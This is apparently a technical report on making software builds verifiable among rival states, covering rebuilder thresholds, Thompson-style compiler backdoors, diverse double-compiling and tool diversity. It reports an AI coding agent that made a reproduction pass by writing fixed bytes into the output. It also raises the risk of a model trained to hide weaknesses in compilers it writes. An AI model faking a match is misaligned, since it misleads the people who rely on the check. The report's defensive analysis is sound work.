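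Ten files are enough to show whether a state did the work, but they can't replace a comparison of the whole binary. If one object file out of 400 contains a backdoor, a request for ten has a 1 in 40 chance of including it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* rejects spot checks of compressed models for the same reason and favors recomputing everything where possible.

States can still help each other in secret. One government can do the build and pass the binary and every object file to an ally before the deadline, and both can then submit separate, valid commitments. Both reports will be true if the first government is honest and its machines are uncompromised, but they rest on one build, so an attacker who compromises it can corrupt both reports. The Reproducible Builds summit listed, only as an optional feature, a way to verify that a rebuilder did the build. Its notes also say of signed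 build reports that "if someone wants to lie, they can lie."

If enough states collude to meet the threshold, they can still vouch for a false binary. The control system would accept it, and so would any state that relies on the count. A state that rebuilds the software itself would get a mismatch, so each of the seven has a strong reason to keep its own facility even if the agreement requires only five reports.

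### How many rebuilders existing systems have

Running a rebuilder is cheap. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* describes one at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts that runs on a refurbished PC with 16 gigabytes of memory, although the researchers used two larger virtual machines for the initial setup. It checks for new packages every five minutes, rebuilds them with rebuilderd and publishes the results. The researchers found that 16 packages related to Certbot, a tool that websites use to obtain security certificates, did not match because of a packaging mistake that nobody had noticed.

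Few others have followed. In May 2020, Arch Linux's *Reproducible builds progress report #2 and package rebuilders* counted two or three rebuilders, one of them Arch's own. The list in ArchWiki's *rebuilderd* now has five entries, but the link to one has been dead since March 2025 and another is the official Arch rebuilder. That leaves three outside rebuilders, run by the Lucerne group, a laboratory at New York University and a volunteer. By the formula above, three rebuilders can tolerate one liar. Debian, a much larger project, is in the same position. Debian Wiki's *puclic/known rebuilderd instances* lists five operators. Four give a public address, and one of those is the project's own.

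Independent rebuilders can be hard to count. kpcyrd (2026), in *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released (also, debian:sid container userland 100% reproducible)*, explains why a tool that queries several rebuilders does not yet display how many parties reproduced a package. A user may enter three web addresses, two of which belong to the same operator, and the software cannot reliably detect this. States would know who their rebuilders are, but they might not know that two governments had hired the same contractor.

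Software that enforces a threshold exists but is new. In *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, kpcyrd (2025) announced a program that installs a Debian package only if "at least X of my N trusted rebuilders" confirm it. Each user chooses the rebuilders and the numbers. The documentation of *repro-threshold* describes the program as very experimental and states that it assumes fewer than X of the chosen rebuilders will collude with each other. The program also lets users exempt packages that nobody can reproduce yet, and kpcyrd gives the Linux kernel as an example. The seven states could not accept an exemption that large, because the kernel controls everything else on the machine.

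In Lila, a system for the Nix package collection, each participant's computer automatically reports every build it completes, with the hash of the build instructions and the hash of every output, and signs the report with its own key (Malka and Engelen, *Lila*, 2026). Collecting hashes suits rival states better than collecting a bare "match" or "no match", because anyone can later see which rebuilders agreed with one another. Lila has gathered more than 150,000 reports, but they come from a small group of users and all go to one central server. The signatures should prevent the server from forging a report, but it could presumably leave one out.

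A log that nobody can edit unnoticed, as in CHAINIAC, would deal with that. CHAINIAC also comes closest to what the seven states would need, because a release does not count until enough developers, servers and build verifiers have approved it. The group approves a release with a single compact signature, which records any server that was offline or refused to sign. Companies could show their source code only to the build verifiers, under a confidentiality agreement. But CHAINIAC is a research prototype. Nikitin and colleagues measured real build times on four machines and extrapolated them to groups of up to 127, so their results are weak evidence of how a large set of independent rebuilders would behave.

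For years, several contributors have separately compiled each release of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network. They sign the hashes of their results and publish the signed hashes in a shared repository. These builders do not have to be Bitcoin Core developers, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *the core issue beneath the binary verifying trust*. New builders add their own key with their first report (fanquake, 2022, *contrib*), and the project checks that the key is there and the signature is valid. Those checks cannot show that two keys belong to different people, or that a late signer did not copy hashes already in the repository.

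The contributors also share a build environment that guarantees the same compiler and libraries. This is why their hashes agree, but it also means that a single fault in the compiler could affect every build.

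## Detecting a subverted compiler by diverse double-compiling

If all seven states compile the release program with the same compiler, anyone who subverts that compiler can put the same backdoor into all seven builds. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described such an attack in 1984, and for two decades many specialists thought it was undetectable. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) can detect it by using a second, unrelated compiler to check whether the first compiler's binary corresponds to its source code.

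### Thompson's attack

A compiler is itself a program, and its developers often compile each new version with the previous one. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who were studying the security of the Multics operating system, pointed out that a backdoor in a compiler could therefore survive recompilation. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (Silva and Pereira, 2025) describes a compiler with such a backdoor, built by Thompson, that recognized two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a way in for the attacker. When it compiled its own source code, it added both pieces of malicious code to the new compiler. The attacker can delete the malicious source after compiling it once. The compiler's source is then clean, but every compiler that the subverted binary builds from it is subverted too.

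An attacker targeting the seven states would go after the release program instead of the login program. The compiler might insert a rule into the release program that counts one particular signature as five. Because the build manifest identifies the compiler by its hash, all seven states would use the same subverted binary, get the same malicious release program and honestly report a match. Separate facilities, secret commitments and extra rebuilders would not detect the attack.

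Recompiling the compiler first does not help either. The subverted binary turns the clean source into an exact copy of itself, so that check also ends in a match. Compilers are too large and change too often for engineers to check their machine code by reading it. Thompson also altered the tool that displays machine code in readable form so that it hid the backdoor.

Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. In his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), the main work on DDC, Wheeler wrote that the group never detected it. He corrected this in *Dissertation Errata for “Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling”* (2019). A bug made the compiler slightly larger every time it compiled itself, and the group eventually noticed. According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust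 through Diverse Double-Compiling*, they then tinkered with the compiler until the self-copying broke, and Thompson is not sure they ever understood what they had found. A government that planted such a backdoor would presumably test it more thoroughly.

Simpler attacks on compilers have already affected the public. In 2009 researchers found a virus that infected compilers for the Delphi language, so that every program those compilers produced carried the virus. In 2015 attackers persuaded app developers to use a tainted copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The security company FireEye estimated that the tainted copy added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps.

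### How the test works

The programmer Henry Spencer suggested the idea behind DDC in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler worked out the details, proved that the test works under stated assumptions, and tried it on real compilers.

Let A be the compiler binary under test and P the compiler that supposedly built it. Their source code is *a* and *p*. T is an unrelated compiler that can compile *p*. Write c(*s*, X) for the file that compiler X produces from source *s*. The test has three steps:

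1. Compile P's source with T. The result is stage 1 = c(*p*, T).
2. Use stage 1 to compile A's source. The result is stage 2 = c(*a*, stage 1).
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

Developers often build a compiler with itself, in which case *a* and *p* are the same and there is only one source to review.

Wheeler recommends doing an ordinary rebuild first, to check whether c(*a*, P) gives A. This check cannot expose Thompson's attack, but if it fails, the testers have probably missed some input to the original build, and DDC would fail for the same reason.

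Two different compilers rarely produce identical files, so stage 1 will almost certainly differ from P. But both are translations of the same source code, so they should behave alike. If two C compilers translate a program that adds 2 and 2, the two binaries will differ, yet both will print 4. Stage 1 and P are themselves compilers, so their output is another binary. Since both carry out the instructions in *p*, they should write the same file when they receive *a*. P's file is A, and stage 1's file is stage 2.

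For example, suppose that a compiler built from A's source sorts a program's functions by name before writing them to the file, that T leaves them in their original order, and that A was built with itself. The order of the functions in any binary then depends on the compiler that made it, and what the binary does depends only on its source unless the compiler adds something.

| File | How a state gets it | If A is clean | If A is subverted |
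|---|---|---|---|
| A | From the developers | Sorted, no backdoor | Sorted, with backdoor |
| Ordinary rebuild | A compiles *a* | Sorted, no backdoor: matches A | Sorted, with backdoor: matches A |
| Stage 1 | T compiles *a* | Unsorted, no backdoor | Unsorted, no backdoor |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1 compiles *a* | Sorted, no backdoor: matches A | Sorted, no backdoor: does not match A |

The ordinary rebuild gives a match in both cases. DDC distinguishes them because A takes no part in producing stage 2.

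If T contained the same backdoor as A, T would insert it into stage 1, which would insert it into stage 2, and stage 2 would match the subverted A. If T contained a different backdoor that also targeted this compiler, stage 2 would match neither the clean A nor the subverted one.

### The proof and its assumptions

Wheeler's main theorem is that if stage 2 equals A, then A corresponds exactly to *a*, meaning that it does what the source specifies and nothing else. The theorem needs two substantive assumptions:

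- T translates *p* correctly.
- The compiler that *p* describes translates *a* correctly.

By the first assumption, stage 1 does what *p* specifies. By the second, stage 1 translates *a* correctly, so stage 2 does what *a* specifies. If A has the same bytes as stage 2, then A also does what *a* specifies.

A second theorem shows that an unsubverted compiler will pass. If P is a faithful translation of *p*, P built A from *a*, and the compiler described by *p* is deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from *a*, then stage 2 must equal A. If they differ, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the theorem does not show which one. Wheeler derived both theorems with an automated prover and checked every step with a separate program.

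Only the second theorem requires determinism. A compiler whose output varies can therefore cause a false alarm, but it cannot make a subverted A pass.

T only has to compile *p*, so it can be slow or lack most of the features of a commercial compiler. It can even have bugs and backdoors, as long as they do not affect that compilation.

### Testing the assumptions against a hostile government

In the seven-state example, the most likely attacker is one of the seven. Suppose this state has subverted A. It does not need to subvert its own T, because it can falsely report a match. But it still has to deceive the other six governments, each of which will run the test at home with a compiler of its choice.

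To fool one of the governments, an attacker must have planted code in that government's T that has exactly the same effect as the code in A. Wheeler argues that this favors the defender, who can choose T after the attack. The defender can also write a new compiler or keep the choice of T secret.

That argument is strong against a criminal and somewhat weaker against an intelligence service. In his dissertation, Wheeler imagines a government assigning hundreds of experts to such attacks over decades. Few compilers can compile the source of a large modern compiler, so the attacker could list the likely choices and try to subvert all of them. The states can make this harder by fixing the hash of A before anyone chooses a T. They can also use an old T that predates A, if their copy comes from well-protected media.

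Silva and Pereira object that DDC still rests on at least one trusted compiler and can fail if both compilers are compromised. They are right, and Wheeler accepts this. A state could test T with a third compiler, but it would eventually have to trust a compiler it had not tested. Wheeler compares a pass to proof in court rather than in mathematics, because each further test with a different T adds evidence.

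An attacker can also subvert a compiler through its source code. Suppose an attacker adds self-copying malicious code to the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from version 3. Reviewers who read only versions 1 and 3 will find nothing wrong. If version 2 built version 3, *p* is the malicious source, stage 1 will contain the malicious code, and DDC will report a match. Reviewers therefore have to read *p* as carefully as *a*. Requiring a compiler that builds itself is simpler, because T then compiles the reviewed source directly.

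The file a state tests must be the file it uses. A subverted operating system could supply a clean copy of A for comparison but run a different one. Wheeler proposes shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from its disk on another machine. The test, like an ordinary rebuild, should run on a clean offline machine.

An attacker can also make A's output vary in some obscure way. This will not get a backdoor through, but honest states will get mismatches they cannot explain, and after enough of these, officials may stop taking mismatches seriously. The states should therefore reject any compiler that does not give the same output every time on their own machines.

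### Trials on real compilers

Wheeler first tried DDC on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), with GCC as T. The first comparison failed for two reasons, although nobody had tampered with anything. Because of a bug in tcc, the version that had been compiled by tcc itself stored some small constants in four bytes where one was enough, so the instructions were longer but did the same thing. tcc also stored a certain kind of 10-byte number in a 12-byte space and never set the two spare bytes, so they contained whatever was already in memory. Wheeler changed tcc's source to avoid both problems and got an exact match.

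This trial showed that the method works, but it was weak evidence that tcc was clean. GCC had also compiled the first tcc in the chain, so a backdoor from GCC could have reached both sides of the comparison.

A trial on two small Lisp compilers included a real backdoor. The researcher Goerigk had written both, one clean and one that inserted malicious code when it compiled a login program. Both could reproduce themselves exactly from the clean source. With an unrelated Lisp system as T, stage 2 matched the clean compiler and differed from the subverted one. When Wheeler compared stage 2 with the subverted compiler, the difference showed at once that the subverted compiler contained code to detect the login program.

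GCC itself was much harder to test. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but gave up because Fedora had not recorded enough about how the binary was built. Wheeler then built a fresh copy of GCC 3.0.4 and tested it with Intel's C compiler as T. Three newer versions of GCC were unsuitable because Intel's compiler could not easily compile them.

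Wheeler ran into three innocent problems:

- The finished compiler contained the full name of the folder in which it was built, so both builds had to use the same folder.
- The build instructions used an old form of a standard command, which current systems no longer accepted by default.
- GCC's build procedure was supposed to recompile everything at each stage, but it copied one library from the previous stage. The finished compiler was therefore a mixture of code from two compilers.

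The third took a long time to find. GCC's manual contained a hint, but its significance was not obvious beforehand. After Wheeler corrected the procedure, the results were identical. He tested only GCC's C compiler and trusted the assembler, linker, standard library and operating system.

Few people have used DDC since. Wheeler's web page describes a 2018 thesis by Yrjan Skrimstad, who planted a Thompson-style backdoor in a compiler for the language Go and detected it by using three different compilers. In 2023 Niklas Rosencrantz did something similar for a hypothetical theft of Bitcoin. Wheeler considers the identical builds of the Mes C compiler on three Linux distributions to be the first publicly acknowledged use of DDC on a binary by anyone but himself. But all three builds used versions of GCC and many of the same underlying components, so Wheeler thinks they add only limited confidence.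 The developers later got the same result with tcc.

Some newer work aims to make suitable compilers easier to obtain. In *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, Huberdeau (2026) announced pnut, a C compiler that can build itself and then tcc from readable source files and any standard Unix command shell. Several unrelated programs can serve as that shell, so testers could start from different ones and check whether the results agree. The project's ultimate goal, according to a funder's description, NLnet's *Pnut*, is a fully reproducible way to build GCC. In February 2026 Huberdeau was still packaging the whole chain so that others could repeat the build.

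No published trial has had rival organizations run DDC independently on a complete toolchain, as the seven states would need to do. The published trials suggest that the first attempt will produce mismatches with innocent causes, so the states should expect to spend months investigating them before the control system goes into service.

### Seven compilers, one binary

DDC lets the states use different compilers to check one shared compiler, and then all use the shared compiler to build the release program. Without this check, one backdoor in the shared compiler could defeat all of them. Building the release program with different compilers would avoid that risk, but the binaries would differ, so the states could not check them against each other.

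The procedure could look like this:

1. The states choose a compiler that builds itself. They review its source and record the hashes of the source and of the binary, A.
2. Each state then picks its own T, whether by buying it, writing it, or growing it from a very small program. (GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes a collection of software that starts from a 357-byte program, although in 2023 a 25-megabyte binary was still needed to run the process.)
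3. Each state compiles the agreed source with its T. The seven stage 1 files will normally all be different.
4. Each state uses its stage 1 to compile the same source again. The seven stage 2 files should be identical.
5. The states commit to the hashes of their stage 2 files before revealing them, as they do for the release program.
6. If all seven hashes equal the hash of A, the states enter A in the build manifest, and everyone compiles the release program with it.

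The states could even adopt the stage 2 file as their compiler in place of A, because seven unrelated compilers that lead to the same file are better evidence than any developer's assurance. If A differed from that file, they would still want to know why, but they would already have a replacement.

If every rebuilder uses the same subverted compiler, their builds can match and still all be compromised, so adding more rebuilders does not help. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) reduces this risk because the attacker could escape detection only by also subverting the compilers used to test the shared one.

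The five-out-of-seven threshold would be a poor rule for approving the compiler, since the other states could outvote the only state with a clean T. The states should instead explain every mismatch before they adopt a compiler. Requiring unanimity is more practical for the compiler than for the release program, since the compiler will seldom change. An urgent fix to the release program needs no new DDC as long as the tools stay the same.

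A state could still obstruct the others by reporting a false mismatch, but they can check the report if the state hands over its T. They can then run the two compilations themselves and see whether they get the same stage 2. A secret T is harder to attack, but a result obtained with it convinces only the state that owns it. A state could therefore run the test twice, once with a secret compiler for its own assurance and once with a compiler it is willing to share.

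The choice of A matters too. A large compiler such as GCC produces faster programs, but it is hard to review and few other compilers can build it. The release program mostly checks signatures and counts them, so speed is unlikely to matter much. A small compiler written in a plain, well-documented form of C would be easier to review, and more compilers could build it, so each state would have more candidates for T.

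### What DDC leaves uncovered

The compiler is only one of the programs that handle the binary. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary build tool other than a compiler can also carry a self-copying backdoor through a rebuild from clean source. If the states test only the compiler, they will miss such a backdoor. Wheeler handles this by treating every tool that could interfere as part of the "compiler", including the linker, the libraries and, if necessary, the operating system. The states would then need the source code of all these programs and a separate environment in which to rebuild them. This is a much larger job than the GCC trial, so the states have a good reason to keep the toolchain small.

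DDC also does not test whether the compiler's source is harmless. In 2016 programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled. DDC would not normally flag this, because a compiler whose source contains such a feature will pass. A pass does let reviewers look for unwelcome features in the source instead of in machine code.

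Compiler bugs are harder to deal with. In 2015 Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr showed that an attacker who knows of a compiler bug can write innocent-looking source code that the compiler mistranslates into a backdoor. Their example was sudo, a program that controls administrator rights on Unix systems. If someone did this to the release program, reviewers could approve its source, the compiler could pass DDC, and all seven binaries would match and contain the backdoor. The states would have to fix known compiler bugs quickly and be suspicious of needlessly complicated code in the release program.

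A compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, such as CompCert, would remove most of these bugs. But Silva and Pereira point out that the proof guarantees nothing if someone has tampered with the compiler's own binary. DDC could check that binary, and a proven compiler would also be a good choice for T.

None of these tests can check the processor. Wheeler thinks DDC could in theory be extended to chips, since computers are used to design and make other computers. But testers would need a way to establish that two chips are identical, and small defects make even untampered copies differ. They would also need the chip's exact layout, which manufacturers often keep secret even from the companies that design the chips.

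## How much variety of tools is enough

Seven national builds can have more in common than the compiler. Each build also depends on an operating system, a processor and people, and different countries often get these from the same few places. The states have to work out what their builds share and how much variety they can manage.

### Where national builds overlap

All seven states deliberately build with the same compiler, linker and libraries, so variety in these tools belongs in the diverse double-compiling (DDC) test. The operating system, hardware and staff can vary in the ordinary rebuild too, since a reproducible build should give the same bytes on any machine that can run the tools. The costs in this table are rough judgments.

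| Layer | What real variety requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler ancestry | Test compilers with no source code in common, which the shared compiler's family did not compile | High for a large compiler, moderate for a small one |
| Libraries | Standard libraries from separate projects in the DDC test, since a linker can copy library code into a binary | Weeks of adapting code |
| Operating system | Different kernels, not two versions of Linux | Low, plus some adapting of tools |
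| Processor and firmware | Chips and start-up code from companies that answer to different governments | Low for a second computer, billions for a domestic chip industry |
| Download sources | Copies of every input by separate routes, before the states agree on hashes | A few days |
| Staff and contractors | No person or company working for two states, and two teams within each state | Salaries of specialists who are hard to find |

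A government that moves its build from Debian to Ubuntu adds little variety, because Ubuntu's developers start from Debian's packages and both systems run the Linux kernel. Debian has about 37,000 source packages and 380 million lines of code, by Cascadian's count, which is too much to read in full. Repeating the build on a separately written kernel such as FreeBSD's, which can run many Linux programs, takes much less work than reading all that code.

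Download sources matter most before the manifest exists. If all seven states fetched the compiler from one website and an attacker had already replaced it there, they would record the bad file's hash in the manifest, and that file would pass every later check. Wheeler advises comparing copies that separate parties have kept, and using more than one hash algorithm in case someone breaks one of them.

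Hardware is the hardest layer to vary. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya would have each state trust only chips made and assembled at home, but few countries could do this. The MIRI paper also describes SAFER PATH, a research design that spreads a computation over several untrusted processors so that no single bad processor can corrupt it. The processors must be physically different for this to work, but the prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip.

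### Counting by ancestry

Suppose the seven states have chosen a small C compiler to share, and each has picked its own compiler for the DDC test and its own computer for the builds. They nominally have seven test compilers and seven build computers.

| State | Test compiler | Family | Build computer | Processor design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GCC from Debian | GCC | American server | Intel |
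| 2 | GCC from Red Hat | GCC | European server | AMD |
| 3 | GCC compiled by a ministry | GCC | Ministry's own brand | Intel |
| 4 | Clang | LLVM | Japanese server | Intel |
| 5 | Intel's current C compiler | LLVM | American workstation | Intel |
| 6 | AMD's C compiler | LLVM | Taiwanese server | AMD |
| 7 | Huawei's BiSheng | LLVM | Chinese server with a Hygon chip | AMD |

LLVM is a set of compiler parts that many companies build on, and Hygon developed its first server chips from a design it licensed from AMD. So the seven flags cover only two compiler families and two processor designs. Names are also unreliable over time. The Intel compiler that Wheeler used to test GCC was a separate program, but Intel has since replaced it with one based on LLVM.

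Compilers in one family can also share faults. The compiler for the Rust language uses LLVM to produce machine code. For *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), researchers had an AI agent turn known LLVM bugs into Rust programs. They kept only the programs that behaved differently under the faulty and corrected compilers.

A compiler descends both from earlier source code and from the compilers that produced its binary. Wheeler wants the test compiler to be unrelated to the compiler under test in both ways. Ideally, the compiler under test should never have compiled any version of the test compiler, even the earliest, because it could have planted code there that later protects its own backdoor. Wheeler thinks this would be difficult to do. Clang is a separate program from GCC, but GCC compiled its early versions, so by this stricter standard all seven test compilers may descend from GCC.

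Open-source developers have disagreed about whether different versions of the same compiler provide enough variety for DDC. They were discussing the identical Mes builds on three Linux distributions that came out of a December 2019 summit. *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (Reproducible Builds, 2019) explains that each developer used a different major version of GCC to build an initial Mes, then used that to build the final one. In *GNU Guix report on the summit*, Linderud (2019) objected that this was not really DDC: "It's all still just gcc." Orians, who created the tiny program from which Guix now builds its compilers, agreed with Linderud. Wheeler disagreed in *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!* (2020).

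The match is good evidence against a backdoor in one distribution's copy of GCC, but almost no evidence against a backdoor that all three versions inherited from an earlier GCC. The developers hoped to repeat the comparison with Clang and Microsoft's compiler, and Microsoft's would have added a third compiler family.

A newer case shows that variety in build tools has become inexpensive but can easily mislead. In *Matching Hashes* (2026), the developer 0xB10C used Nix to reproduce the official Bitcoin Core program, which is built with Guix. The two systems have separate package collections and patches, though both compile with GCC. The reproduction effort had stalled for much of three years before an AI coding agent finished it, using about a week and a half's allowance on an ordinary subscription. But the agent got the last few bytes to match by writing fixed values into the output, and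 0xB10C did not review its roughly 80 sets of changes. A state that did this would be copying part of the deployed binary instead of rebuilding it, so the states should forbid any build step that takes bytes from that binary.

### Growing a compiler from a few hundred bytes

One way out of the ancestry problem is to start from a program so small that a person can check every byte. Linux distributions normally start from a collection of ready-made tools that nobody has inspected, about 250 megabytes in the case of GNU Guix. Guix now starts its compilers from hex0, the 357-byte program mentioned earlier:

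1. The program hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the bytes they stand for. The digits 58, for example, become a one-byte processor instruction.
2. Engineers use it to build hex1 and then hex2, which let programmers name a place in the code instead of working out its position by hand.
3. These lead to M0, a simple assembler, and then to a very small C compiler written in assembly language.
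4. That compiler leads to M2-Planet, which compiles a larger subset of C.
5. M2-Planet compiles Mes, which includes an interpreter for the language Scheme in about 5,000 lines of simple C. The interpreter runs MesCC, a fuller C compiler written in Scheme.
6. MesCC compiles a modified version of tcc, which leads to GCC 2.95.3, released in 2001, and from there to newer versions.

The 357 bytes count as source because the commented listing of hex0 contains one pair of digits for each byte, so an engineer can compare the two by hand. Running hex0 on its own listing should also reproduce the 357 bytes exactly. The seed was down to 181 bytes by October 2025, according to *GNU Mes' Full Source Bootstrap fixes "Trusting Trust"* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025).

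This would give the seven states a test compiler built without using any existing compiler. If tcc can compile the small compiler they share, they could stop there and avoid building a long series of old GCC versions. A modern GCC requires that series because GCC has needed a C++ compiler to build it since 2013, so engineers must first build an older version that needs only a C compiler.

Some unchecked binaries remain. The process in Guix runs on an ordinary Linux kernel and relies on a 25-megabyte program to manage the steps, which a contributor writing in *GNU Mes 0.25 released* called the "dark secret" of the full-source bootstrap. Nieuwenhuizen points to projects that run the steps on a minimal kernel instead of Linux, but these still depend on the processor and its firmware.

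The method also shifts much of the trust to source code. Someone has to read every program in the chain, because a backdoor in the source of tcc would survive however small the seed was. If all seven states built their test compilers through the same chain, they would all inherit the backdoor. The seed is therefore a good basis for only one or two of the seven test compilers.

### Whether separate authors make separate mistakes

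This all assumes that compilers with different authors will not fail in the same way. The best-known test of that assumption, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), used missile-defense programs rather than compilers. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the specification with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

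Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such tests if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. All the shared failures that the researchers first examined involved programs from both universities, so using two universities had not helped much.

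Knight and Leveson tested one small problem, mostly with inexperienced programmers, and did not conclude that using several versions is useless. They rejected the practice of multiplying the versions' failure rates together, which assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, went further and argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

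*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. It used the same specification with 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test.

| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Students | AI coding agents |
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
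| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 127 | about 115 |

Most of the faulty AI programs had the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the company or the programming language did not reliably help. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

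Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst trio. Voting removed mistakes peculiar to individual programs but not the mistake they had in common. Adding more rebuilders likewise does not reduce common-cause failure.

Other studies of AI-written code differ somewhat on how much variety comes from using different models. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models the same tasks and found largely the same vulnerabilities, with only three unique to one model. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that different models tend to produce different types of bug. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model repeats certain patterns across different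 kinds of application. Using several models therefore probably adds some variety, and using one model several times adds little. Test results can easily overstate the variety. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes programs that failed on different inputs because of the same underlying fault.

These results are weaker evidence against DDC than they might seem because, as Wheeler points out, the experiments tested for accidental mistakes over a million inputs, while DDC checks for a deliberate change on essentially one, the compiler's own source. Two programmers may well misunderstand the same piece of geometry, but they will not both write the same self-copying backdoor by accident. The remaining danger is that the test compiler and the shared compiler mistranslate the source in the same way. Wheeler expects this to be rare in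 mature compilers, which usually have to compile themselves as part of their own tests.

### Compilers written by AI

Until recently, writing an unrelated C compiler was a large project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote one from scratch for about $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Newer models could presumably do the job for less, and the states' test compiler would not have to compile anything as demanding as Linux.

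That is very attractive for DDC, because a state could order a new test compiler after fixing the hash of the shared one. Quality looks like a manageable problem. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) reports 19 failures in the existing versions of ten utility programs and five in the AI-written versions when both were given random input. A bug in the test compiler will also usually cause a false alarm or a failed build, which wastes time but does not let a backdoor through.

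Ancestry is the bigger problem. The agents wrote Carlini's compiler in Rust, so anyone who compiles it with the standard Rust compiler gets a binary that descends from LLVM. They also used GCC as a reference for correct behavior, and the model had presumably learned from the source code of both GCC and LLVM. A state could remove the LLVM ancestry by asking for a compiler in plain C and compiling it with tcc built from the seed.

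If all seven states had the same AI model write their compilers, that model would be a new common cause of failure. Whoever controls it could train it to hide a weakness in every compiler it writes. Reviewers could read the source code, but 100,000 lines is a lot to check, and other AI reviewers might have the same blind spots. The states should use models from different companies in different countries, and should count all compilers from one model as a single family.

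### A minimum for the seven states

Suppose one processor design secretly adds a backdoor to the release program during compilation, and the deployed binary contains the same backdoor. Every honest state that builds only on that design will report a match. If there are *m* such states, and *f* dishonest states also report a match, the false binary gets *m* + *f* matches. The agreement requires five matches to accept a binary, so *m* + *f* must be no more than four to keep the false one out.

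| Dishonest states | Most states that may share one design | Designs needed for seven states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

The government most likely to have planted such a backdoor is one of the seven, so assuming no dishonest states would be foolish. But four designs are hard to find, since the shared compiler is a binary for one type of processor. It is easier for each state to use two designs. If every state builds on two computers with different designs and reports a match only when both agree, one bad design can't fool an honest state, and only dishonest states vote for the false binary. The same arithmetic applies to kernels and firmware.

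A reasonable minimum, as a judgment and not an established standard, would be:

- **Test compilers:** at least three unrelated families across the seven states, including one grown from a tiny seed and one written after the states fix the hash of the shared compiler. Each state runs the test with two families, at least one of which no rival supplied.
- **Computers:** two per state, with different processor designs, firmware and kernels.
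- **Inputs:** two copies of every file, which separate teams obtain by separate routes.
- **People:** no contractor in common between states, and no employee who can alter both of a state's builds.

Computers are a small part of the cost. Most of the money would pay engineers to review the compilers and keep two different systems producing the same bytes.

This minimum assumes that at most two states lie and that an attacker can subvert one component at each layer but not two in exactly the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for processors, because Intel and AMD are both American and China might reasonably count them as one. China's second computer could use a Chinese processor of another type and run the shared compiler through an emulator, a program that imitates the required processor. Wheeler thinks emulation gives part of the benefit of different hardware, and that an attacker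 would find it hard to subvert an emulator written specially for the test. Emulation would be slow, but the release program is small and the states would not rebuild it often.

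## Finding the cause of a mismatch

Most mismatches in open-source software have innocent causes, and most of the seven states' mismatches probably will too. But engineers can't tell from the hashes alone whether the cause is a stray timestamp or a backdoor, so they have to find the input or build step responsible. A report of "no match" gives them little to work with, so each state should publish both its hash and its binary, which contains no secrets. A state that made up a hash to obstruct the others won't be able to produce a file with that hash.

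The states should also keep everything from a failed comparison, because a state that wipes its build machine too early may destroy the only evidence of an intrusion. F-Droid's server discards the app when a build or a later check fails, so Nanni and colleagues had to modify the server to study the mismatches.

### What the pattern of results suggests

| Pattern | Likely causes | Why it is not conclusive |
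|---|---|---|
| One state differs | A mistake, a faulty or compromised machine, or a false report | That state may have the only clean machine |
| Several states share the same other hash | Something they have in common, such as a kernel or a processor design | The larger group may have the bad component, or allies may have agreed on a file |
| Every state differs from every other | Clocks, folder names or random numbers | The harmless differences may conceal a harmful one |
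| All states agree and only the deployed binary differs | Tampering with the official build or the installed file | The build team may have used an input that the manifest omits |

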